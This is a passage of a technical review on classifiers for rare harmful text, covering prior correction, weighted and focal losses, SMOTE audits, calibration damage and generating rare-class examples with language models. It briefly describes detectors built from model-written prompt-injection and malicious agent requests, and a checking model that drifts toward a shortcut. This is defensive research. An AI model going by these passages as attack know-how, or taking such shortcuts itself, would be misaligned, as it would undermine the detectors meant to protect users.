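Elkan proved an equivalent formula for two classes, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives it for any number of classes.

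For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the model learned from balanced classes, the training odds were 1 to 1. At 1% prevalence the deployment odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and the probability is 1/12, or about 8.3%. The table gives the corrected probability for other scores from the same model.

| Score from the balanced model | At 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.04% |
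|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.36% |
| 0.99 | 91.7% | 50% | 3.8% |
| 0.999 | 99.1% | 91.0% | 28.6% |

The formula also works in reverse, to find the threshold for the balanced model's scores. If a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms, the threshold in true odds is 1 to 50. At 1% prevalence, this becomes odds of 99/50 in the balanced model, or a score of 0.66. At 0.04% prevalence, the same cost ratio gives a threshold score of 0.98. A threshold copied from one platform to another can therefore be badly wrong even if the model and the costs are the same.

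The correction assumes that the training examples of each class are typical of that class in deployment. For this to hold, according to Saerens and colleagues, whoever assembles the training set must select examples by their label alone, not by their content. A team that collects threats through a keyword search breaks this condition because it misses threats that lack the keywords. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the assumption is weak for rare classes in any case, since a handful of training examples cannot represent all the variety in deployment.

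If the new prevalence is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. Their method starts with the training prevalence as its estimate. It corrects every score using the current estimate, takes the average corrected probability as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on balanced classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, and correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting them with the true share gave 94.0%.

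That is a good result at 10%, but an error of almost five percentage points would make the estimate useless for a category at 0.04%. The older method they compared against has the same weakness. It solves for prevalence from the share of texts flagged and the classifier's known error rates. If a classifier had 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, but the team believed the false positive rate was 0.9%, they would estimate a prevalence of 0.15%, nearly four times the true figure.

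### Loss functions for imbalanced data

Researchers have designed several alternatives to a plain class weight, mostly for image recognition. Focal loss, from Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, came from a setting in which a detector examines about 100,000 locations per image and nearly all of them are background. Each easy background location adds only a little to the loss, but together they outweigh the few objects. With $p_t$ as the probability assigned to the correct class, focal loss is

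$$-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t.$$

At $\gamma = 2$, which worked best in their experiments, an example with $p_t = 0.9$ keeps a hundredth of its usual loss, while one with $p_t$ of 0.5 or below keeps at least a quarter. If the 9,900 harmless messages all have $p_t = 0.99$ and the 100 threats all have $p_t = 0.3$, their total cross-entropy losses are about 99 and 120, respectively. Focal loss reduces these totals to about 0.01 and 59, so almost all further learning comes from the threats.

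Focal loss weights each example by how difficult it is, whatever its class, so it also emphasises hard negatives, which should be useful for safety text. The drawback is that mislabelled examples look difficult too, as *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) points out for this whole type of method.

Cui and colleagues' own method changes the class weights. Weights in inverse proportion to class size often perform poorly when the imbalance is large, and practitioners had been using the square root instead. Their explanation is that examples overlap, so the thousandth example of a class adds less than the tenth. If a class contains $N$ distinct prototypes, $n$ examples are worth an effective number of

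$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N},$$

and the class weight is proportional to $1/E_n$. With $N = 1{,}000$, 100 threats count as about 95 and 9,900 harmless messages as about 1,000. The threats then get a weight 10.5 times that of the harmless messages, instead of 99 times. Cui and colleagues use the same $N$ for every class because they have no good way to estimate it separately. This is a poor fit for safety text, where "everything harmless" is far more varied than any one harmful category.

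Cao and colleagues instead gave rare classes larger margins. A margin is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the best score of any other class. In their theory, the bound on a class's error grows with $1/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, where $\gamma$ is now the smallest margin in the class and $n$ its number of examples. Moving the boundary between two classes takes margin from one and gives it to the other, so the task is to minimise

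$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

with $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ fixed. The solution makes each margin proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, so the 100 threats would get a margin about 3.2 times as large as that of the harmless messages. During training, the loss subtracts this margin from the score of the correct class, and the model has to exceed it.

Logit adjustment is another form of the prior correction. A logit is a model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes the basic version, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit after training. For a class that makes up 1% of the training data, this multiplies the odds by 99, so a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.5. Engineers can also build the adjustment into the training loss or scale it by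 a strength $\tau$, as in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022).

The result is correct when all classes are equally common, which suits image benchmarks that score every class equally. A detector for real traffic needs a different target, based on how common each class actually is and how serious each kind of error is. Combining logit adjustment with balanced sampling also corrects for the same imbalance twice. In an image experiment in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it from 62.4% to 48.7% on the common classes and from 47.2% to 45.0% overall.

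### Retraining only the final layer

The last layer of a neural network turns the features computed by the earlier layers into class scores. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) found that networks learned the best image features when trained on data with its natural class proportions. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data was then enough to move the decision boundary. Cao and colleagues similarly got better results when they trained without weights at first and added them later, at a lower learning rate.

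For text, this suggests keeping a language model's embeddings fixed and training a small weighted classifier on top. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large the weight should be in that case. For $d$ features, $n$ examples and a rare-class share of $\pi$ in the training set, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d}{n}.$$

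The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for limited data. With embeddings of 768 numbers and 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 belong to the rare class, the weight is about 160 instead of 99. The formula works only if $\delta < 2\pi$, which means the number of rare examples must exceed half the number of features. With 768 features and fewer than 384 rare examples, no weight equalises the errors.

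The derivation assumes that the data in each class follow a bell curve and that the loss is squared error, though Stromberg and colleagues also saw a tendency toward larger weights in image experiments. In their theory, weighting also beat undersampling, especially with little data. But equal error rates are the wrong goal for most safety detectors. If both rates were 10%, a detector run on a million messages would flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

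### Do weights still matter after long training?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of class weights can disappear as a network trains. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and the number of images labelled as dogs. In another test, they removed part of one class, which clearly changed the predictions, and using weights to compensate did not restore the balance.

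The reason lies in how cross-entropy behaves once a network classifies every training example correctly. For an example with a large margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 99 thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. The network can keep lowering its loss by making all its margins larger, and the fixed difference of 4.6 matters less as they grow.

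Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, studied how weights affect linear classifiers. They proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, training converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how quickly training reaches that boundary. If no straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights also affect where the boundary ends up.

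Copying examples also has no lasting effect on the boundary when the training set is separable, because copies don't change which examples are nearest to it. SMOTE's points have no lasting effect either if the classifier is linear. Undersampling can have a lasting effect because it may delete the harmless messages nearest the boundary.

Researchers disagree about how to stop the effect of class weights from fading during training. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly disables units during training, did not. In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that L2 regularisation made no difference for imbalanced image classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating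 Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to cross-entropy. They replaced it with a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as $1/m$. A weight then rescales the margin by a constant factor, so its effect does not fade as margins grow. On imbalanced image data, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Wang and colleagues add that the effect of correcting the logits during training, including with the margins of Cao and colleagues, also fades without regularisation or early stopping.

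Early stopping ends training before the network has fully fitted the data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show why class weights help at that stage. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two common classes and 10 of each of two rare ones. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the common classes from each other by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare classes from each other only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weights do not change the final result. The explanation applies best to a classifier with several harmful categories, because a detector with only two classes has one distinction to learn.

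There is little direct evidence on fine-tuned text models. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights also faded in this experiment, but models with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. BERT is usually fine-tuned for only three or four, so class weights should still work in a normal run. However, the experiment used one dataset, with no rare class and unusual training settings. The experiments by Stromberg and colleagues and by Zhao and Thrampoulidis used images.

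For text classifiers, the more practical problem is that nobody knows how much a class weight has affected the finished model. A weight of 50 may have multiplied the odds by 50, by 10 or barely changed them, depending on the length of training and the regularisation. The prior-correction formula then gives wrong results, because it requires the prevalence that the model's scores reflect. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) suggests using the model's own average prediction instead of the class frequencies in the training labels. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in twelve comparisons on image data.

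Overconfidence causes another error. If a model has trained so long that its log-odds are around 20, a correction of 4.6 barely changes its decisions. A threshold chosen on held-out data avoids both problems because it depends only on how the finished model ranks texts.

### When reviewers can read only so many flags

Often people can check only a limited number of texts. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, look for the rule that finds as many rare cases as possible without flagging more than a given share of all texts. The best rule ranks texts by how much more likely they are under the rare class than under the common one, and flags from the top until it reaches that share. They also prove that the same rule would minimise errors if the rare class had some other prevalence, so limiting capacity acts like changing the weights given to the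 two kinds of error.

An engineer can score a recent sample of traffic and set the threshold so that reviewers can handle the number of messages above it. If reviewers can handle 2,000 of a million daily messages, the threshold is the score that 0.2% of the sample exceeds. This requires no labels, calibration or estimate of prevalence.

Fraiman and Fraiman also propose a measure for detectors that flag more messages than reviewers can check. This effective recall is the ordinary recall multiplied by the fraction of flags checked, assuming reviewers choose them at random. At 0.04% prevalence, the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 10,356 of a million messages. Reviewers who checked 2,000 of these at random would find about 70 of the 400 real cases, an effective recall of 17%. If a stricter threshold gave 60% recall and a 0.17% false positive rate, the system would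 flag about 1,940 messages, and reviewers could check them all and find 240 cases. This comparison assumes that reviewers ignore the classifier's scores. If they worked from the highest score down, they would do as well with the looser threshold.

Moving the threshold improves where the system cuts the ranking, but not the ranking itself. Fraiman and Fraiman therefore also built the capacity limit into the training of a support vector machine. On credit card default data, this gave better results than moving the threshold after training, but they did not test it on text.

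A capacity limit also implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the lowest-ranked message that reviewers read has a 4% chance of being a real case, then by Elkan's rule the cutoff treats one miss as being as bad as 24 false alarms. A company that considers a miss worse than that has a reason to hire more reviewers. A percentile threshold also keeps the number of flags constant when the prevalence changes. If threats double after a public event, the system still sends reviewers 2,000 messages and may miss more of the real cases.

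## Does rebalancing improve a classifier, and what does it do to its probabilities?

Resampling takes more work than moving the threshold, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the classifier's ranking of examples or leads to better decisions than a well-chosen threshold would. Results on this differ across studies, mostly because the studies used different classifiers and different measures of success. Nearly all of them used tabular data rather than text, and in most of them the rare class made up at least 1% of the data.

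### Weak and strong classifiers

The best evidence for oversampling is György Kovács's 2019 benchmark. According to a November 2026 audit of SMOTE research by Intharah and colleagues, Kovács ran 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four classifiers (nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a neural network). Averaged over the datasets, every classifier did better on every score with SMOTE than without oversampling. Mean ROC-AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree. The choice of oversampling method mattered much less, since the best of the 85 beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 for each classifier.

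The benchmark leaves out the two main alternatives to oversampling, class weights and a tuned threshold. It also leaves out boosted tree ensembles, which build many small trees in sequence and are among the most accurate classifiers for tabular data. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, add that Kovács chose each method's settings by their results on the test data. Training with an oversampler involves more settings to try than training without one, so it has more chances to score well by luck.

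Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested SMOTE and its variants on 73 datasets with seven classifiers, including the boosted ensembles LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. When they chose settings on the test data, these methods improved the ROC-AUC of all seven. When they chose settings on separate validation data, as an engineer would have to, the gains for XGBoost and CatBoost were no larger than the variation between runs. The table gives average results for six of the classifiers with settings chosen on validation data.

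| Classifier | ROC-AUC, untreated | ROC-AUC, SMOTE | F1, untreated, threshold 0.5 | F1, SMOTE, threshold 0.5 | F1, untreated, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| AdaBoost | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.454 | 0.487 | 0.482 |
| LightGBM | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.504 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
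| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, SMOTE raised F1 for every classifier. For all but the neural network, tuning the threshold gave almost the same F1 without any synthetic data. Copying examples worked about as well as SMOTE, with an F1 of 0.525 for CatBoost. The neural network, which had a single hidden layer, gained much more from SMOTE than from a tuned threshold but still did far worse than untreated CatBoost.

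Elor and Averbuch-Elor conclude that balancing helps weak classifiers and not strong ones, but their division between weak and strong depends partly on the results it is supposed to explain. They introduce LightGBM as one of their three strong classifiers, then list it among the weak ones after finding that balancing raised its ROC-AUC by 0.011.

Sakho and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2026, according to Intharah and colleagues. They compared ten strategies on 13 tabular datasets, including deep generative and diffusion models that learn to produce new rows. On most datasets, LightGBM, tuned random forests and logistic regression did about as well without rebalancing. One of the team's own modifications of SMOTE looked promising only after they had made the data more imbalanced.

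### Why G-mean rewards a moved threshold

Many studies that favour SMOTE measure success by G-mean, the geometric mean of recall $R$ and the share of other texts that the classifier correctly leaves alone, $1-F$:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{R\,(1-F)}.$$

Intharah and colleagues found that 41 of 71 studies used G-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity, more than any other measure. A classifier that flags almost nothing has a G-mean near zero however well it ranks texts, so anything that makes it flag more will raise its score. G-mean does not include precision, so a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.94 at any prevalence, even at 0.04%, where only 3.5% of its flags are correct.

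The audit uses a simple case to show how closely G-mean matches the effect of balancing. If the scores in the two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, G-mean is highest at the cutoff midway between the two averages, which is exactly where a classifier trained on balanced classes puts its cutoff.

For example, suppose scores average 0 for ordinary texts and 2 for the rare class, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and 1% of texts belong to the rare class. Without balancing, the cutoff is 3.3, the score above which a text is more likely to be rare than ordinary. Balancing the training data moves the cutoff to 1.

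| | Untreated data, cutoff 3.3 | Balanced data, cutoff 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 9.7% | 84.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 15.9% |
| G-mean | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Precision | 67% | 5% |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

G-mean nearly triples, even though the classifier separates the classes no better. At a prevalence of 0.04%, the lower cutoff would give a precision of about 0.2%.

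### The 2026 audit

Intharah and colleagues ran a benchmark to find out how much of SMOTE's effect is of this kind. They compared SMOTE and nine related methods with four simpler options: untreated data, class weights, copied examples and a tuned threshold. They used 110 datasets and six classifiers, including a single decision tree, random forests (which average many trees) and gradient boosting. SMOTE could not run on four datasets because they had too few rare examples, which left 106 datasets and 636 dataset-classifier pairs.

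| Measure | Share of pairs in which SMOTE beat untreated data |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE's median gain was 0.056 in G-mean and zero in ROC-AUC, as expected if it mainly moves the cutoff. SMOTE also worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 pairs. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the rare class, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

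With random forests and gradient boosting, a tuned threshold beat SMOTE in G-mean by a median of 0.039 and 0.040, respectively. This comparison favoured the threshold, because the team had chosen it to maximise G-mean. However, tuning the threshold did not change the ranking or the probabilities, and untreated random forests had a slightly higher PR-AUC than those trained with SMOTE. Class weights did not differ from SMOTE on G-mean, ROC-AUC, PR-AUC or the Brier score. The results were similar when the team tuned one setting of each classifier.

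Text vectors have far more features than most of these tables. The audit's closest match to text is a separate test on five datasets with at least 100 features. In that test, SMOTE beat untreated data in 24 of 30 comparisons by G-mean, but in only 9 by PR-AUC.

The team also tested TabPFN-3.5, a tabular foundation model pretrained on millions of artificial datasets that can predict the labels of a new table in a single pass. On the 38 tasks where the comparison was possible, adding SMOTE lowered its median ROC-AUC by 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, and raised its Brier score by 0.012. Without resampling, it ranked examples better than the random forest and gradient boosting did. It is the model in the audit most like a pretrained language model, because it also applies knowledge from earlier training to a new task. But it reads numbers in tables, so its results are only weak evidence about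 text.

Researchers who invent new versions of SMOTE report much better results. Intharah and colleagues examined 69 studies that proposed a method, and in 68 of them the researchers rated their own method best overall. The exception was also the only study with a preregistered protocol. Across 29 papers, the proposed method beat plain SMOTE in 79.0% of the 1,395 published comparisons that had a winner. The advantage was smaller on precision, with 62 wins and 47 losses.

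Some of this advantage probably comes from how the researchers ran their tests. In 35 of 71 studies, they chose settings using the evaluation data. One team picked the best of 294 configurations for its own method and the best of 2 for SMOTE. Only one study compared against plain class weights, and only three compared against moving the decision threshold.

The audit team then tested nine of the simpler variants against SMOTE on 42 tasks, using the same protocol throughout. With random forests and gradient boosting, no variant's median ROC-AUC or PR-AUC differed from SMOTE's by more than 0.002. AI agents had to write five of the variants from their published descriptions, and two of those five did not reproduce the original results. Intharah and colleagues conclude that, for tabular data, a new SMOTE variant should no longer count as a contribution in itself.

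### What balancing does to the probabilities

A classifier trained on balanced data gives probabilities that are too high for real traffic, as the prior-correction formula implies. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used 24 simulated scenarios and data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant.

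In the cancer data, undersampling, copying and SMOTE all left ROC-AUC between 0.79 and 0.80, no better than without balancing, but the probabilities changed much more. The calibration intercept is the amount one must add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. It was about 0.06 for the untreated model and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing, so the balanced models overstated the odds of cancer about fourfold. The prior-correction formula predicts almost exactly this overstatement for a training set with 19.2% malignant cases. In the simulations with a 1% prevalence, the overstatement was at least 90-fold.

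Balancing changed the decisions at a threshold of 50%. The model trained without balancing found 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the other women. The balanced models found roughly 70–75% and cleared 74–78%. Lowering the unbalanced model's threshold to 19.2% gave similar results. But doctors who relied on the balanced models' inflated probabilities would send too many women for specialist surgery. At referral thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, a measure that subtracts weighted false alarms from correct referrals.

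In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to support vector machines, random forests and boosted ensembles. They simulated 18 scenarios with prevalences of 50%, 20% and 2%, and compared 30 combinations of classifier and correction in each. On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than its untreated counterpart. They saw the same overestimation in records from 34,098 intensive care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days of admission.

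In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the class balance of the training data. The models predicted outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis deaths and low blood sugar. Copying rare cases lowered the median ROC-AUC by 0.002 and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01, while undersampling had no clear effect. The median Brier score rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. For detecting undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, XGBoost had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 with or without copying, but copying worsened its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162.

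A model trained without rebalancing can also give poor probabilities. One such model in that study, which predicted cardiovascular death, had a calibration intercept of −3.30 and was about as badly calibrated after resampling.

The damage also varied widely between models. Andersen and colleagues found that copying examples raised the Brier score of a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care only from 0.016 to 0.017. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, random forests trained on copied examples often stayed well calibrated, although they did not in the intensive care data. A likely reason is that fully grown trees fit each training example closely, so extra copies change little. The effect of class weights fades in neural networks for a related reason. The size of the error in a fine-tuned text classifier is therefore hard to know without measuring it.

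### Can recalibration repair the damage?

When classes are resampled at random, without synthetic examples, the prior-correction formula can undo much of the distortion in the predicted probabilities. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested such a correction in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, using simulated data and records from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well. But resampling and then correcting does not improve ranking over training on the original data.

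Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often failed to make rebalanced models as good as models trained without rebalancing. They recalibrated by refitting only the intercept, which shifts all log-odds by the same amount. This corrects predictions that are too high on average, but not predictions that are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Oversampling often caused this second error at a prevalence of 2%. The study therefore doesn't show that other recalibration methods would fail.

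More flexible methods did better in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), which tested random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a step-shaped curve that never decreases. Both learn from labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. Liu measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten groups by probability and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequencies.

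| Training data | Calibration error | ROC-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Copied examples | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE with Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |
| SMOTE with isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 | 0.508 |

SMOTE harmed calibration less here than in the clinical studies, and both recalibration methods corrected the harm. But they also removed SMOTE's advantage in ROC-AUC, partly because the recalibration set took 30% of the training data. The comparison doesn't include a recalibrated version of the untreated model, so SMOTE may not have contributed to the low errors in the last two rows.

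Liu also reports that the prior-correction formula, which corrects the probabilities distorted by undersampling, does not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes the rare-class examples as well as their share of the training data.

Undersampling did the most harm on a dataset with just 34 rare examples among 2,417, where it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the training set having only about 50 examples, because another balanced sample of the same size gave an error of 0.397. But since both samples were balanced, the comparison can't rule out balancing itself as the cause.

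Recalibration is also difficult for very rare categories, because an engineer has to fit the curve to labelled data in which each class appears at its natural frequency, and few of those examples belong to the rare class.

### Resampling before the split

Many published results for SMOTE are too good because the researchers resampled the data before setting aside a test set. Suppose a team has 100 threats and 9,900 harmless messages. They use SMOTE to create 9,800 more threats, then put a random fifth of the combined data in the test set. Of the 1,980 threats in the test set, only about 20 are real. Each of these 20 was the seed for 98 synthetic threats, most of which are now in the training set. The classifier has therefore trained on examples closely related to almost every threat it is tested on, a problem called leakage.

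The test set in this example is also balanced, which inflates precision. To avoid both problems, the team has to split the data first and resample only the training part. In cross-validation, where each part of the data is used once as the test set, they have to resample the training data separately in each round.

Intharah and colleagues describe how, in 2021, Vandewiele and colleagues identified more than 20 studies that claimed to predict preterm birth almost perfectly. The scores collapsed when the data were split before oversampling. The audit also found eight studies in the medical literature that directly compared resampling before and after the split, and all eight reported that resampling first inflated the results.

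The audit team drew a random sample from 14,738 papers that apply resampling to a practical problem, and could check 110 applications in full. In 46 of them, the researchers made the mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it. In 41, they resampled only the training data, and in 23 they did not say which they had done. After weighting by period, the team estimated that researchers make this mistake in 37% of applications, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 48%. Researchers compared resampling with class weights or a tuned threshold in only 9 of the 110 applications, and assessed calibration in only 2.

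### Where oversampling does help

Oversampling is useful when an engineer cannot change the threshold, for instance in an old system that outputs only "flag" or "don't flag". For strong classifiers in that case, Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend simply copying rare examples, because SMOTE gave no benefit beyond that. They recommend SMOTE for weak classifiers when nothing better is available, and for teams that already know good settings from similar data.

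Rebalancing also improved ranking in some studies. At a prevalence of 2%, every correction Carriero and colleagues tried raised ROC-AUC for support vector machines and random forests but lowered it for XGBoost. In the data on low blood sugar, Andersen and colleagues found that undersampling raised a random forest's ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the gain did not extend to the top of the ranking, where a detector of rare texts has to work. The Brier score also worsened, from 0.016 to 0.118.

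The effect of rebalancing may also depend on the data. In the papers that Intharah and colleagues audited, new methods beat SMOTE more often on datasets whose rare examples lay close to or among the common class. This could be relevant to safety text, which has many hard negatives, but the analysis was exploratory and most of the comparisons came from the new methods' inventors. The audit also cites a 2026 benchmark by R. Liu and Luo, in which resampling was more competitive on datasets with several classes than on those with two. Resampling may therefore help a classifier that distinguishes threats, self-harm and hate speech more than one that only separates harmful text from harmless text.

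None of these studies settles the question for text. Of the datasets of known size in the audited papers, half have nine or fewer features, while a sentence embedding has hundreds. Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to tables for this reason. The two results closest to a small classifier trained on fixed embeddings also differ. Balancing did not improve ranking for logistic regression, but it greatly helped the neural network in Elor and Averbuch-Elor's study.

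## How do language models write examples of a rare category?

People can read and check a threat or self-harm message written by a language model, which they cannot do with SMOTE's vectors. But the message may not belong to the category the engineer asked for. Generation methods differ in how much real text they need and in how they determine each example's label.

| Method | Real rare-class text needed | What fixes the label | What can make it wrong |
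|---|---|---|---|
| Definition alone | None | The category named in the prompt | The model refuses, or writes something milder |
| Definition with varied speakers, settings or styles | None for the texts themselves | The prompt or, more safely, a later check | The chosen speaker or setting leads to harmless text |
| A few real examples | Dozens | The label the examples share | The model imitates some other feature of the examples |
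| Paraphrase | An original for each paraphrase | The original's label | Rewording removes what made the text harmful |
| Fine-tuned generator | A labelled training set | The labels in that set | The generator learns labelling errors, or its training rewards mismatches |

### Starting from a definition

The simplest method is to give a model a definition of the category and ask for examples. Ant Group used it for *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a family of detectors for attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and run code. The developers defined 160 kinds of malicious request and gave each definition to 74 open-source models, for up to 11,840 prompts. In a second round, they added an example to each prompt. A model had written that example in the first round, so it contained no new information about real attacks.

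Training on either round alone worked nearly as well as training on both. On the developers' own benchmark, their largest detector had an F1 of 96.7% when trained on the first round, 96.6% on the second and 97.0% on both. On requests adapted from five public datasets, the figures were 90.2%, 91.4% and 91.3%.

Real harmless text is much easier to collect than real harmful text, and it gives a generator examples of how users write. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, used such text to build detectors for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. Their generator received a definition and real harmless queries, and wrote unsafe ones. A second model was then given one real and one generated query, and had to identify which was real and explain its choice. These explanations were used to revise the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeated.

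Lakara and colleagues tested the detectors on real queries that people had labelled. Using the cycle instead of generating everything in a single pass raised macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection and from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic queries. Only 46 of the 200 queries in the off-topic test were off-topic, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.44, almost the same as the detector trained on single-pass data.

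The weakness of this design is that every harmless training text is real and every unsafe one is generated, so any remaining trace of the generator's style also indicates the class. The second model could take the same shortcut. When the team let that model's prompt change too, the model gradually shifted from picking out generated text to picking out harmful text.

### Varying the speaker and the target

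Repeating one prompt tends to produce similar texts, so engineers vary the speaker, setting or register. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, combined 2,285 short descriptions of imaginary speakers with 34 identity groups and asked for both a positive and a negative view of each group. They sent the resulting 155,380 prompts to eight models. In a comparison with one of these models, adding a speaker raised the average distance between text embeddings from 0.42 to 0.58.

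Zhang and colleagues labelled each text by a vote of six classifiers and language models, and only 13.9% of the 791,283 usable texts came out as hateful. Half the prompts had asked for positive views, so at most about 28% of the texts written from negative prompts were hateful. Labelling all of those texts as hate speech because their prompts asked for hostility would have been wrong for most of them.

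### Synthetic imputation: five real examples at a time

With a few dozen real texts, an engineer can show the generator what the category looks like. In Timoneda (2025), in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect at least 50 real texts from the scarce category.
2. Have GPT-4o write the new texts one at a time. For each, draw five of the real texts at random, put them in the prompt and ask for one text with the same tone and a similar length, but with different content, names, countries and topics.
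3. Read the results, and revise the prompt if the texts stray from the category or resemble one another too closely.
4. Train the classifier on the real and generated texts together, ideally at least 200 for the category.

Step 2 makes a fresh draw for each prompt to keep the output varied. If an engineer generates 101 texts from 50 originals, each original appears in about ten prompts, but nearly always alongside different texts.

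The prompt also names the category, which the model may apply differently from the people who labelled the original examples. One of the paper's two tasks was to find nostalgic sentences in party manifestos. In its illustration, the five examples include a pledge to give the Sami Parliament more control over decisions about Sami culture, which is hardly nostalgic on its face. The generated text, which describes the 1960s in Canada as "a transformative era" of school reform, is more obviously nostalgic than most of the examples it was based on.

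Of the 1,200 sentences in the manifesto data, 151 were nostalgic. The second task was to recognise speeches that leaders gave abroad, which made up 218 of 843 speeches. For each task, Timoneda kept only some of the real texts, generated replacements for the rest and trained the language model RoBERTa. The table gives F1 for the category of interest.

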